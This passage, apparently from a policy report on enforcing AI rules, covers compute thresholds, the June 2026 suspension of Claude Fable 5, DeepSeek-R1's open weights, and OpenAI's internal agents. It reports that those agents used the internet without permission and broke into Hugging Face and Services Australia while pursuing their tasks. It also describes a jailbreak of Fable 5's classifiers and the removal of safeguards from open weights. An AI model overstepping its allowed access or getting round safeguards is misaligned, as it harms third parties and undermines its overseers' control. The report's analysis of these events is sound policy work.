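OpenAI's models show why training compute has become a less reliable guide to capability. The company released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and the more capable GPT-5 in August. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had focused on the later stages of training, where extra compute was then bringing larger gains. A limit set just below GPT-4.5's total would therefore have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5. The European threshold would still have covered both, since Epoch put even GPT-4, from 2023, at about 2 × 10^25.

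Much of that later training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from a score. The guidelines have no specific rule for these attempts, but the general rule about capabilities seems to include them, and so does the treatment of discarded synthetic data. The difficulty is therefore largely for outsiders trying to estimate the total, because reinforcement learning's computation consists mostly of running the model repeatedly, which looks the same from outside a building as serving customers.

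The count excludes computation used at inference. In December 2024 ARC Prize, which runs a set of visual puzzles for AI systems, tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 at two compute settings. With the same training compute, the model scored 75.7% at the lower setting and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computation per puzzle. A company can therefore sell two quite different levels of capability while declaring the same training compute.

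The threshold also loses force as training methods improve. Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Their data ended in 2023 and measured how well models predict text, so any extrapolation is a guess. If the trend had held for the 24 months between the Act's entry into force and the start of fines, the compute needed to match a 10^25 model would have fallen as follows:

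- at eight months per halving, to about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP
- at five months, to about 4 × 10^23
- at 14 months, to about 3 × 10^24

On the middle figure, the cluster of 1,000 H100s with a supermarket-sized cooling plant would need about 36 days, compared with 290 days for the full 10^25 floating-point operations.

Legislators expected this. Recital 111 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls 10^25 an initial threshold, to be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve and supplemented with tests of capability. Article 51 obliges the Commission to amend the number when necessary, but it was still 10^25 in the July 2026 text. The Commission could lower it to catch efficient models or raise it to spare models that have fallen behind the leaders.

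In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter. Compute is easy to quantify, developers know it before they train, and it generally rises with capability. A regulator can use it to decide which models to examine, then use tests to decide what the developer must do. On this view, GPT-5 doesn't undermine the threshold, because a filter doesn't have to rank the models it catches.

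The defence works well for false alarms, since a provider can contest its classification. It works less well for capable models that fall below the threshold. The Commission can designate such a model later, but it would usually learn of the model's abilities by testing it after release, and so would lose the early warning that makes compute attractive as a measure. A filter also needs frequent adjustment to keep misses rare, and the Commission has not yet adjusted this one.

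California's SB 53 sets a threshold ten times higher than the EU's, at 10^26 operations, and counts the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that a developer adds to an earlier model. The higher threshold exempts more small developers, but more efficiently trained models also fall below it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also used 10^26 and required developers to tell the US government about planned training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

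Biden's order also required companies to report computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, which is about 100,000 H100s. Outsiders could have checked this requirement far more easily than the first, because a cluster of that size is hard to hide.

### Data-centre operators as enforcers

The companies that run data centres have records that a regulator could compare with a developer's declaration. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposed using compute providers in this way, as keepers of records, checkers of claims and enforcers of rules. Rental records alone are enough to clear small customers. A customer that rented 1,000 H100s for 30 days could not have passed 5.2 × 10^24 operations, even with every chip at full speed in the fast 8-bit format. (The guidelines count all operations equally, whatever the number format.)

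The records are less conclusive for large customers, and a developer could also use several operators. If three cloud companies each supplied 4 × 10^24 FLOP towards one model, the total would be 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, but none of them could tell that from its own records. Splitting the main pre-training run is awkward because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Generating practice attempts for reinforcement learning is much easier to split because each machine can work on its own.

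It also matters which government the operators would answer to. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) collected data on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. They found the projects with an AI search tool and checked every entry by hand. American companies operate 18% of the projects but 48% by investment value, which they use as a proxy for computing capacity. Chinese companies operate 5% by value, but this is probably an underestimate because little information about Chinese projects is public.

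Richardson and colleagues combine this with an estimate from Synergy Research Group, a market-research firm, that 54% of the world's data-centre capacity is in the United States:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76

By that count, the US government could claim some legal authority over about 76% of the world's capacity, either because it is on American soil or because an American company runs it. The figure is rough. The study found no operator for projects making up 36% of the investment value, and if all of them had American operators, the share would rise to about 93%. Any Chinese data centres missing from the data would lower the true share. The data also end in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent construction.

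The result is discouraging for the EU because local companies operate only 11% of the value in the study, so a data centre in Europe may well be controlled from a head office in the United States. The EU can put pressure on American operators through their European business, as it does with developers, but it would be asking them to police their customers' work in American data centres. The US government has more legal power over these operators, but it has dropped its own reporting order.

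Operators also have a conflict of interest. Microsoft and Google sell computing capacity to AI developers and develop models themselves, so a developer might hesitate to show them its training records. At Colossus 2, SpaceXAI, as the operator, could suspend Anthropic's or Cursor's machines without cutting the power to all three companies. But if SpaceXAI's own training run broke the limit, the regulator would have to rely on SpaceXAI to stop it.

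## Suspending a public model: Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Stopping a public product can be much quicker than stopping one company's training run at a shared data centre, where a regulator may need the operator's help. At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department about its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. By the end of the evening, Anthropic had disabled both models for all customers worldwide, three days after their launch.

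*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5, the version for general use, had strong safeguards. Among the most important were classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. When a classifier blocked a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered instead. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only through Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for cyber defence. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms, including Apple, Cisco and Nvidia, had access to Mythos through the programme that month.

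### The order and its legal basis

Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to find weaknesses in software, and in one case it wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a weakness. Their report reached the government. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release before resorting to the letter (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026).

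Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that Anthropic needed a licence to export the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg (2026). He cited the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain them, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

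The order covered only foreign persons. Export law doesn't count American citizens or lawful permanent residents as foreign persons, so they could lawfully have kept using Fable 5. Anthropic shut them out too because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its older models stayed available to everyone. Some accounts make the order broader than it was, including Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models*, which describes a "global pause".

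Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence. According to Just Security, the department had sent such letters fairly regularly to firms exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for this letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and an export regulation covers items at risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. That regulation covers a short list of countries, but the order applied to foreigners from everywhere, including Canada and Britain.

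The order's weakest legal point is whether using a hosted model counts as exporting it. The Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that export rules control the "release" of technology, and that a customer who queries the model never sees its weights or source code.

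Commerce's best reply is that access to a model starts to resemble a transfer if a rival can use distillation, which means training its own model on enough of the first model's answers to gain much of its ability. The law review essay doubts this would succeed, since the same rules exempt a program's compiled form even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to Commerce and thought the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The government withdrew the order a week later.

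### How access came back

Lutnick lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June he allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions named in an annex to his letter, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He did not mention Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, according to his statement in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, and Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July.

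Anthropic made concessions in the meantime. It trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, faster warnings about serious bypasses, and computing capacity for joint research.

Nobody outside the talks knows which of these mattered. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what had resolved the department's concerns, especially about foreign access. The order's original purpose doesn't settle the question either, because the official who spoke to Axios on 12 June had set a different condition for lifting it, which was that the government first strengthen its own security.

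Anthropic also disputed the need for the order. In its tests, much weaker models, including its own Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code as Fable 5. It also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, had judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. That reported judgment is hard to reconcile with July testimony to a House committee by Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the department's export-control bureau. He said that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks, and pointed to CAISI as the body that does such assessments (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic had an obvious interest in the outcome, but other researchers could test its claim about weaker models.

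### Why a letter was enough

The order passed most of the five steps from rule to penalty with little difficulty. It was easy to define what the order covered because Lutnick named two products. He didn't need to set a capability threshold or work out which experiments count towards a training run. It was less clear what counted as an "export", but Anthropic avoided testing this by cutting off everyone's access.

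Detection was easy for the same reason. Millions of people could observe the suspension, because any customer could send Fable 5 a request and find that it no longer answered. The order itself required less, and compliance with it would have been far harder to check. If Anthropic had blocked only foreign persons, a tester in Paris could have confirmed that the block worked there, but nobody outside the company could have told whether a French student in Chicago still had access. Commerce would have needed Anthropic's customer records, which might not have included nationality.

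It was also clear that Anthropic was the company to hold responsible, because it ran the service under its own name and controlled access even where customers reached the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. Lutnick therefore needed no inspectors or access to a data centre. If Anthropic had refused, he could have put pressure on those three companies, which are all American. This would not have worked if Anthropic had published the model's weights.

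The threat of a penalty was credible because detection was nearly certain. By the earlier deterrence arithmetic, a regulator with a 99% chance of successfully penalizing a violation needs a fine of little more than 1% of the company's gain. Legal doubts lower that chance, since a company might defy the order and win in court. Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public and already had one dispute with the Pentagon, chose not to defy the order.

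The order also influenced companies it didn't cover. An executive order of 2 June had asked developers to voluntarily show the government their models up to 30 days before release. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary route.

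That makes the limit effective but somewhat arbitrary. Anthropic had broken no published rule, and outsiders could see that the models were gone before they could read the order, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. Two days later, four members of Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), including what evidence he had, whether other models had the same abilities, and what would persuade him to restore access. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the country lacks both a standard process for judging such risks and remedies in proportion to them. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process with clear criteria. By comparison, the European Commission's power to keep a model off the market comes from a published law.

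Even with better procedure, a fast shutdown can't take back what customers have already obtained from a model. Customers had three days to use Fable 5, and they kept whatever they got from it, including knowledge of any weaknesses it found in other people's software.

### Inside Anthropic

The order restricted part of Anthropic's internal use because it covered the company's foreign employees, as Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed on the first evening. Under export law, showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* (Gold, 2026) reported that many of the company's staff would therefore be unable to work with the models. The 26 June letter lifted this restriction for Mythos 5, but the restriction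 on Fable 5 remained until 30 June.

Press reports probably exaggerated how many people the restriction affected. Financial Express' *Claude Fable's Indian origin CTO and CPO legally locked out* listed senior staff by nationality, but permanent residents were exempt, so a foreign passport alone did not lock someone out.

Commerce had a stronger legal case for restricting employees' access than the public's. An employee who works directly with the weights has access to the technology itself, which the *Harvard Law Review* essay treats as different from sending prompts. But while customers could check that the public service had stopped, only Anthropic's internal access logs could show whether a Canadian engineer had stopped using Mythos 5.

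Anthropic's American staff could lawfully have kept using the models. Anthropic announced that it had removed access for "all users", but that statement was about its customers and doesn't show whether its American engineers also stopped. If they didn't, the version with fewer safeguards may have stayed in use where outsiders could observe it least. An engineer could have used it to write training code for its successor without breaching the order. The shutdown might even have helped such work by freeing chips that had been serving customers.

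This fit the order's purpose, which was to keep the models from foreign military intelligence. The same letter would have done almost nothing for a government worried about what a model might do inside the company, or about how fast it was helping to build the next one. Development continued, and on 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

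### What customers cannot check

Customers could see that Fable 5 had disappeared on 12 June, but they would have found it harder to tell what came back under the same name on 1 July. The new classifier sent more requests to Opus 4.8. In a later update on biology safeguards, Anthropic named Opus 5 as the model that answers sensitive questions in fields such as virology. Anthropic announced both changes, and it tells users when a classifier blocks a request. A company could change the weights, the classifiers or the fallback model under the same product name without announcing it.

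Outsiders can detect some unannounced changes by testing the model regularly, but it takes work. Say a model refuses 5% of harmless coding requests and a silent update raises this to 8%. For an 80% chance of noticing the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the standard formula gives the number of requests needed:

n ≈ 7.84 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 1,050

The tester needs that many before the update and the same number after it, and so must have started before there was any reason for suspicion. Even then, the tester learns only that something changed, not whether the company retrained the model or adjusted a filter.

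The strength of safeguards is even harder to judge from outside. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's defences. None found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Within days of the launch, Amazon's researchers found a narrower jailbreak. Anthropic makes its classifiers block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and it believes Amazon's technique got past them only within that margin. Ordinary users can see requests being blocked but can't tell how many dangerous ones get through.

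A high success rate can also mislead. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99^100). Real attempts aren't independent, and Anthropic keeps customer data for 30 days so that it can spot people who keep trying. It also reports that the few answers that slip past the new classifier contain too little detail to help an attacker. But the public can't see the monitoring or the answers. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a common scale that would score a jailbreak on the ability it adds, its breadth, the effort needed to turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. A shared scale might have shortened the argument in June, though outsiders would still need evidence for the scores.

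Releases to selected customers are the least visible form of deployment. Fable 5 was back on general sale in July, but most people could not test Mythos 5. In September, Anthropic was still limiting Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences. When OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 in June, it gave the government its list of partners. The government could then object to a particular customer, but independent researchers could not.

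Semafor reported that American officials were already worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. A list of approved partners shows officials who should have access, but they need login records from Anthropic or the partner to find out whether a partner has let somebody else use its account.

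## Open weights after publication: DeepSeek-R1

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in an evening because it controlled every customer's access. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave up that kind of control over R1 on 20 January 2025, when it published the model's weights for anyone to download. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek (2025) claimed that R1 matched OpenAI's o1, a leading closed model of the time, in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

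DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, change and sell the work as long as they keep the licence notice with it. The company also published six smaller models distilled from R1, and offered R1 to the public through its website and a programming interface. Regulators therefore faced both a service that DeepSeek ran and model files that it no longer controlled.

### What Italy could limit

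Within days, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and whether it stored them in China. The Garante sent the request on 28 January and allowed 20 days for an answer, according to its press release *AI* (2025). DeepSeek replied the next day, claiming that it had not entered the Italian market and that European data-protection law did not apply to it. It also said it had removed its app from the Italian app stores.

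The Garante checked and found that the app had gone from Apple's and Google's stores, but that the website still opened and people who had registered earlier could still log in (*Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025*). It concluded that DeepSeek was serving people in Italy and ordered it to immediately stop processing their personal data "in the context of the DeepSeek service". Its grounds included a privacy policy available only in English, the storage of data in China and the lack of a representative in the EU. If DeepSeek disobeyed, it risked criminal penalties and a fine.

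Anyone in Rome with a phone could have made the same checks. The order covers only the service and does not mention the weights. The Garante had no reason to mention them, because someone who runs R1 on a computer in Milan sends no data to DeepSeek. A government worried about what the model could do would have needed a different order and would have struggled to enforce it.

Other companies were already running R1 without DeepSeek's servers by then. Microsoft had added it to its cloud catalogue on 29 January, the day before the order, according to Microsoft's *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry and GitHub* (2025). Amazon's cloud business, AWS, began to offer it on the day of the order, and thousands of customers had deployed it there by March, according to AWS's *DeepSeek-R1 now available as a fully managed serverless model in Amazon Bedrock*.

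The American search company Perplexity retrained R1 to remove what it called Chinese Communist Party censorship and published the result as R1 1776. A user of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, told others about it on 18 February. According to Perplexity's *R1 1776*, the company tested its version on more than 1,000 sensitive questions and found that its reasoning was as good as the original's. By November 2025, Hugging Face listed 11 further retrained models and 12 compressed ones based on Perplexity's version alone. Chinese officials would have had no more power to enforce Beijing's content rules on R1 abroad than Italian officials would have had to get rid of the model.

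### Why nobody can take it back

R1 has 671 billion parameters. Stored at one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes, which fits on one hard drive. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, the download takes about an hour and a half:

671 gigabytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 1 gigabit per second ≈ 5,400 seconds

Each copy works as well as the original, and its owner can run it offline. If DeepSeek deleted its files, people could still download the model from other hosts or get a copy from a friend.

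Running the full model takes more equipment than storing it, but not enough to attract attention. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so nine of them can just hold the weights. At a rule of thumb of 1 MW per 1,000 chips, they draw about 9 kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric shower. That is less than a tenth of the power drawn by the smallest facility in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, which had no distinctive outward sign. The smaller distilled versions need far less, and Microsoft planned to let customers run them on its laptops.

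Copies are also hard to trace to their original publisher. A platform can recognise an exact copy by its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file, but changing even one of the model's 671 billion numbers changes the hash. Distilled models are even harder to trace. DeepSeek made six smaller models by training existing ones from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on R1's answers, so comparing weights would lead an investigator to Alibaba or Meta. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists provenance, or tracing a model's origins, as an unsolved problem.

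People who hold the weights can also remove the safeguards that a developer built into the model, and the developer cannot put them back.

A regulator could therefore do little to stop a breach of a law against publishing a dangerous model. The European Commission can order a recall, but that would bring back only the official copies. A regulator might also be unable to collect a fine, which would then deter nobody. DeepSeek, for example, told the Garante that it had no business in Italy.

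### Limits before publication

A regulator or developer has the most control while the weights are still private. The developer can test the model, release it in stages or decide not to publish it.

Because other people can modify an open model, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) advises developers to consider the full range of likely modified versions, and to give auditors full access to the weights so that they can measure the worst case. OpenAI did some tests of this kind before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. The larger one scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Other leading open models, including a later version of R1, scored about the same.

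A developer could argue from such figures that publication adds little danger, because similar models are already available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this added danger marginal risk, and warns that small increases can add up. If a rule let each new open model score up to two points higher than the best existing one, ten releases could add 20 points without any developer breaking the rule. A fixed ceiling would prevent this, but it would also stop a developer from publishing a model no more dangerous than one people can already download.

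Testing also can't show what people will learn to do with a model after release. The maker of a hosted model can add a filter when it discovers a new kind of misuse, but the publisher of an open one can only warn people.

Staged access allows some of this learning to happen before the weights are published. The developer first offers the model on its own servers and watches how people misuse it. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model as a service on July 16, 2026 and promised the weights by July 27, which allowed a short trial of at most eleven days. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) planned its own test of Kimi K3 for after the weights came out, too late for its findings to influence the decision to publish.

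A developer can prevent all these problems with its own model by not publishing it. If a competitor publishes a similar model a few months later, the decision has only delayed the problems.

Governments can also act earlier, by restricting the computation that developers need. Since 19 November 2026 an American rule has restricted overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites a person familiar with Moonshot, who said the gap between the company's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing. VOA also mentions a delay to GLM-5.5, the next model from the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, but the rule can't explain all of that delay, because the model was due in November and the rule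 took effect only on the 19th. Limits on chips also slow harmless models as much as dangerous ones.

Publishing weights would be less risky if safeguards survived modification. In tamper-resistant training, developers simulate attempts to restore a dangerous ability and adjust the model until those attempts achieve little. A related method, unlearning, aims to erase particular knowledge while leaving the rest intact. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes such methods as promising but early-stage. In November, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* found that existing safeguards typically fail against the range of changes that users can make, and called tamper resistance a central open problem. A regulator could reasonably require developers to try these methods, but shouldn't yet approve a release because of them.

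### Limits after publication

Once the weights are public, a government can still regulate the people and companies that handle them, but each kind of limit covers only some users.

| Limit on | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms that share model files | People who use the most convenient download | Holders of private copies, foreign mirrors and renamed versions |
| Large inference providers | Customers who run the model on a cloud company's computers | Anyone with suitable hardware, and customers of foreign providers |
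| Commercial users | Companies with licences, contracts or reputations to lose | Private individuals, criminals and companies abroad |
| Harmful acts | Anyone the police can identify, whichever model they used | Offenders whom nobody traces, and victims already harmed |

Large inference providers are probably the most useful of these, because they control access to the copies on their own computers. Microsoft turned on content filters for R1 by default but let customers opt out, and a law could remove that option. A provider can also withdraw the model from its own service. According to AWS's *DeepSeek-R1*, the company plans to retire R1 on 30 March 2027, but its customers will be able to move to another host.

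Limits on commercial users depend more on the users' own caution than on inspection. The *National Law Review* article warns that American companies subject to export controls may break the law by the way they interact with a Chinese model. A bank's lawyers will take this seriously, but a fraudster running the same model at home won't. Laws against hacking and fraud cover the fraudster, and they don't require anyone to decide which models are dangerous. But investigators usually start after the damage is done, and must then work out who caused it without the usage records that a hosting company would have kept.

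### How far open models trail closed ones

R1 would be a weak model by late 2026 standards. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that nobody used it for economically valuable work. That is hard to reconcile with R1's thousands of customers on AWS, but their comparison with newer models is more persuasive. They judge that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, both among the leading open models of late 2026, can do many of the coding tasks that customers pay Anthropic for.

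Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's general capability index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 Epoch had estimated the lag at three months, so open models have not been catching up steadily.

The lag seems longer in cybersecurity. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests from mid-2026 on 70 short tasks and on longer simulated attacks, including a 32-step attack on a corporate network. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as a closed model from February on the short tasks and one from the previous November on the network attack. AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It considers the network result weaker evidence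 because it ran fewer tests of that kind, and it thinks its set-up slightly underestimated the open models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cybersecurity lag at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open model.

These estimates may be too short. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance, and concludes that public tests underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, Epoch's estimate of four months would be nearer eight. The post also notes that private tests could overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside hosts, which may serve degraded copies of open models.

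AISI regards the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to repair their systems. If open developers keep pace, it is also roughly how long a limit on a closed model remains useful to a regulator. If the United States had kept Fable 5 off the market for good in June 2026, a lag of four to seven months would have meant that an open model of similar ability appeared on the internet between October 2026 and January 2027. The open model could arrive later, because AISI warns that open developers might not match the unusually large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April. The Decoder reported that when AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together, it beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models.

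### Proposals from 2026 and the case for openness

Most American proposals in 2026 would have been hard to apply to the companies that publish the strongest open weights. A June discussion draft of a federal AI bill would require large developers to disclose a new model's risks before release, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The draft covers both open and closed models, but only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million and reports that it has doubled every year since 2022. Another doubling would still leave the company well below that threshold.

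The White House preferred banning particular Chinese models to a general ban, according to *New York Times* reporting cited in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. In November, Chinese developers still worried that Washington might restrict their models, Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. A ban on a named model becomes hard to define once someone modifies the model. If such a ban had covered R1, officials would have had to decide whether it also covered R1 1776, an American company's version with the Chinese censorship removed. Including it would have required a rule for how much retraining makes a new model, while exempting it would have let anyone escape the ban with a little retraining.

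In July, 25 companies and groups, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, published an open letter against early restrictions on open-weight models, according to The News International's *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans*. They argued that open weights let researchers worldwide examine models and find their flaws, and let small companies compete with large ones. Many signatories make money from open models. OpenAI signed later, although it and Anthropic were reportedly lobbying privately to restrict the Chinese models that undercut their prices.

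People with less to gain also support the argument. AISI, which documented the risks, uses open weights for some of its safety research. It notes that users can keep their data private and that no provider can alter or withdraw a model they depend on. This matters more when a few companies, and the governments with power over them, control the closed models. President Macron complained at the G7 summit in June that the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, according to the *National Law Review* article. Released weights cannot be recalled, which protects a hospital in Lyon from a US cutoff but also prevents the police from taking the model away from criminals.

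Opening models later, after checks, could keep some of these benefits. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes exempting American developers from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable open models on a regular schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The evaluation would come before release, which cannot be undone, but the requirement would apply only to companies that wanted the exemption.

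Publication does make the model itself easier to inspect. A researcher who downloads R1 can be sure that nobody will change it overnight, an assurance that Fable 5's customers never had. Outsiders can also check part of a developer's training-compute figure. R1 uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek claims to have trained the underlying model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula for language models then gives:

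6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The training compute used before reinforcement learning is about a third of the European threshold. But the number of tokens is DeepSeek's own claim, and OSAI Index's *DeepSeek R1* lists the training data as otherwise undocumented.

The model's use is much harder to observe. A company that hosts a closed model can count its users, read its logs and close accounts, but for an open model, outsiders have little more than download counts. People downloaded R1 1776 from Hugging Face 57,030 times in one month of late 2025, but nobody can tell from that figure how many people ran it, where, or for what purpose.

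## Internal use that came to light through incidents: OpenAI's agents in 2026

Outsiders can see from download counts that an open model exists and that people want it, but they may not know about a model that a developer keeps for its own staff. In July 2026 the public learned of such a model at OpenAI because the company had to explain a break-in. The unreleased research model was about as large as OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol. Only a few employees used it, and the company never meant to sell it.

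That summer, agents running inside OpenAI broke into other organisations' computers while looking for material to help them finish their assigned tasks. The victims included Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, and Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's national health insurance scheme, Medicare. These two cases are unusually well documented, so it is possible to work out when OpenAI, the victims and the authorities each found out.

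### Hugging Face: eight weeks of warnings

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026. The date Hugging Face shut the agents out comes from Dubach's blog post, which summarises Hugging Face's own account.

| Date (2026) | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the internet without permission | That team |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads staff to a cybersecurity test, and they let it continue | OpenAI's on-call staff |
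| 5 July | OpenAI takes a compromised internal system offline | OpenAI's incident responders |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests | OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on the 13th | Hugging Face, but not who was responsible |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | The public and the police, but not who was responsible |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the attack to its own agents | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
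| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role | Everyone |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports | Everyone, now including the earlier warnings |

Hugging Face stopped the attack two days after it reached the company's main systems, and announced it three days after stopping it. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to realise that the agents were its own. Before then, on 17 July, it had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

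The two companies worked out what had happened by comparing evidence. After an alert on 19 July about strange activity on its systems, OpenAI found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

The delay is much longer when measured from the first warning. OpenAI's staff had noticed forbidden internet access about 46 days before the attack and 55 days before the company linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach. The alert of 27 June came 23 days before the company made that link, and the discovery of 5 July came 15 days before. OpenAI admits that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response, and that the leaders responsible for incidents had not understood what the agents were doing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning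 signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them.

No outsider could have acted on them either. Even a regulator with the power to pause risky testing, which the Commons committee wants for Britain, would have had no reason to use it on 7 July. OpenAI had reported a software flaw to the supplier the day before, but such reports are routine in the industry, and nobody could have judged from this one how serious the situation was.

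Outsiders eventually had evidence beyond OpenAI's own account. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Two of the three investigators work for METR, which tests what AI systems can do, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

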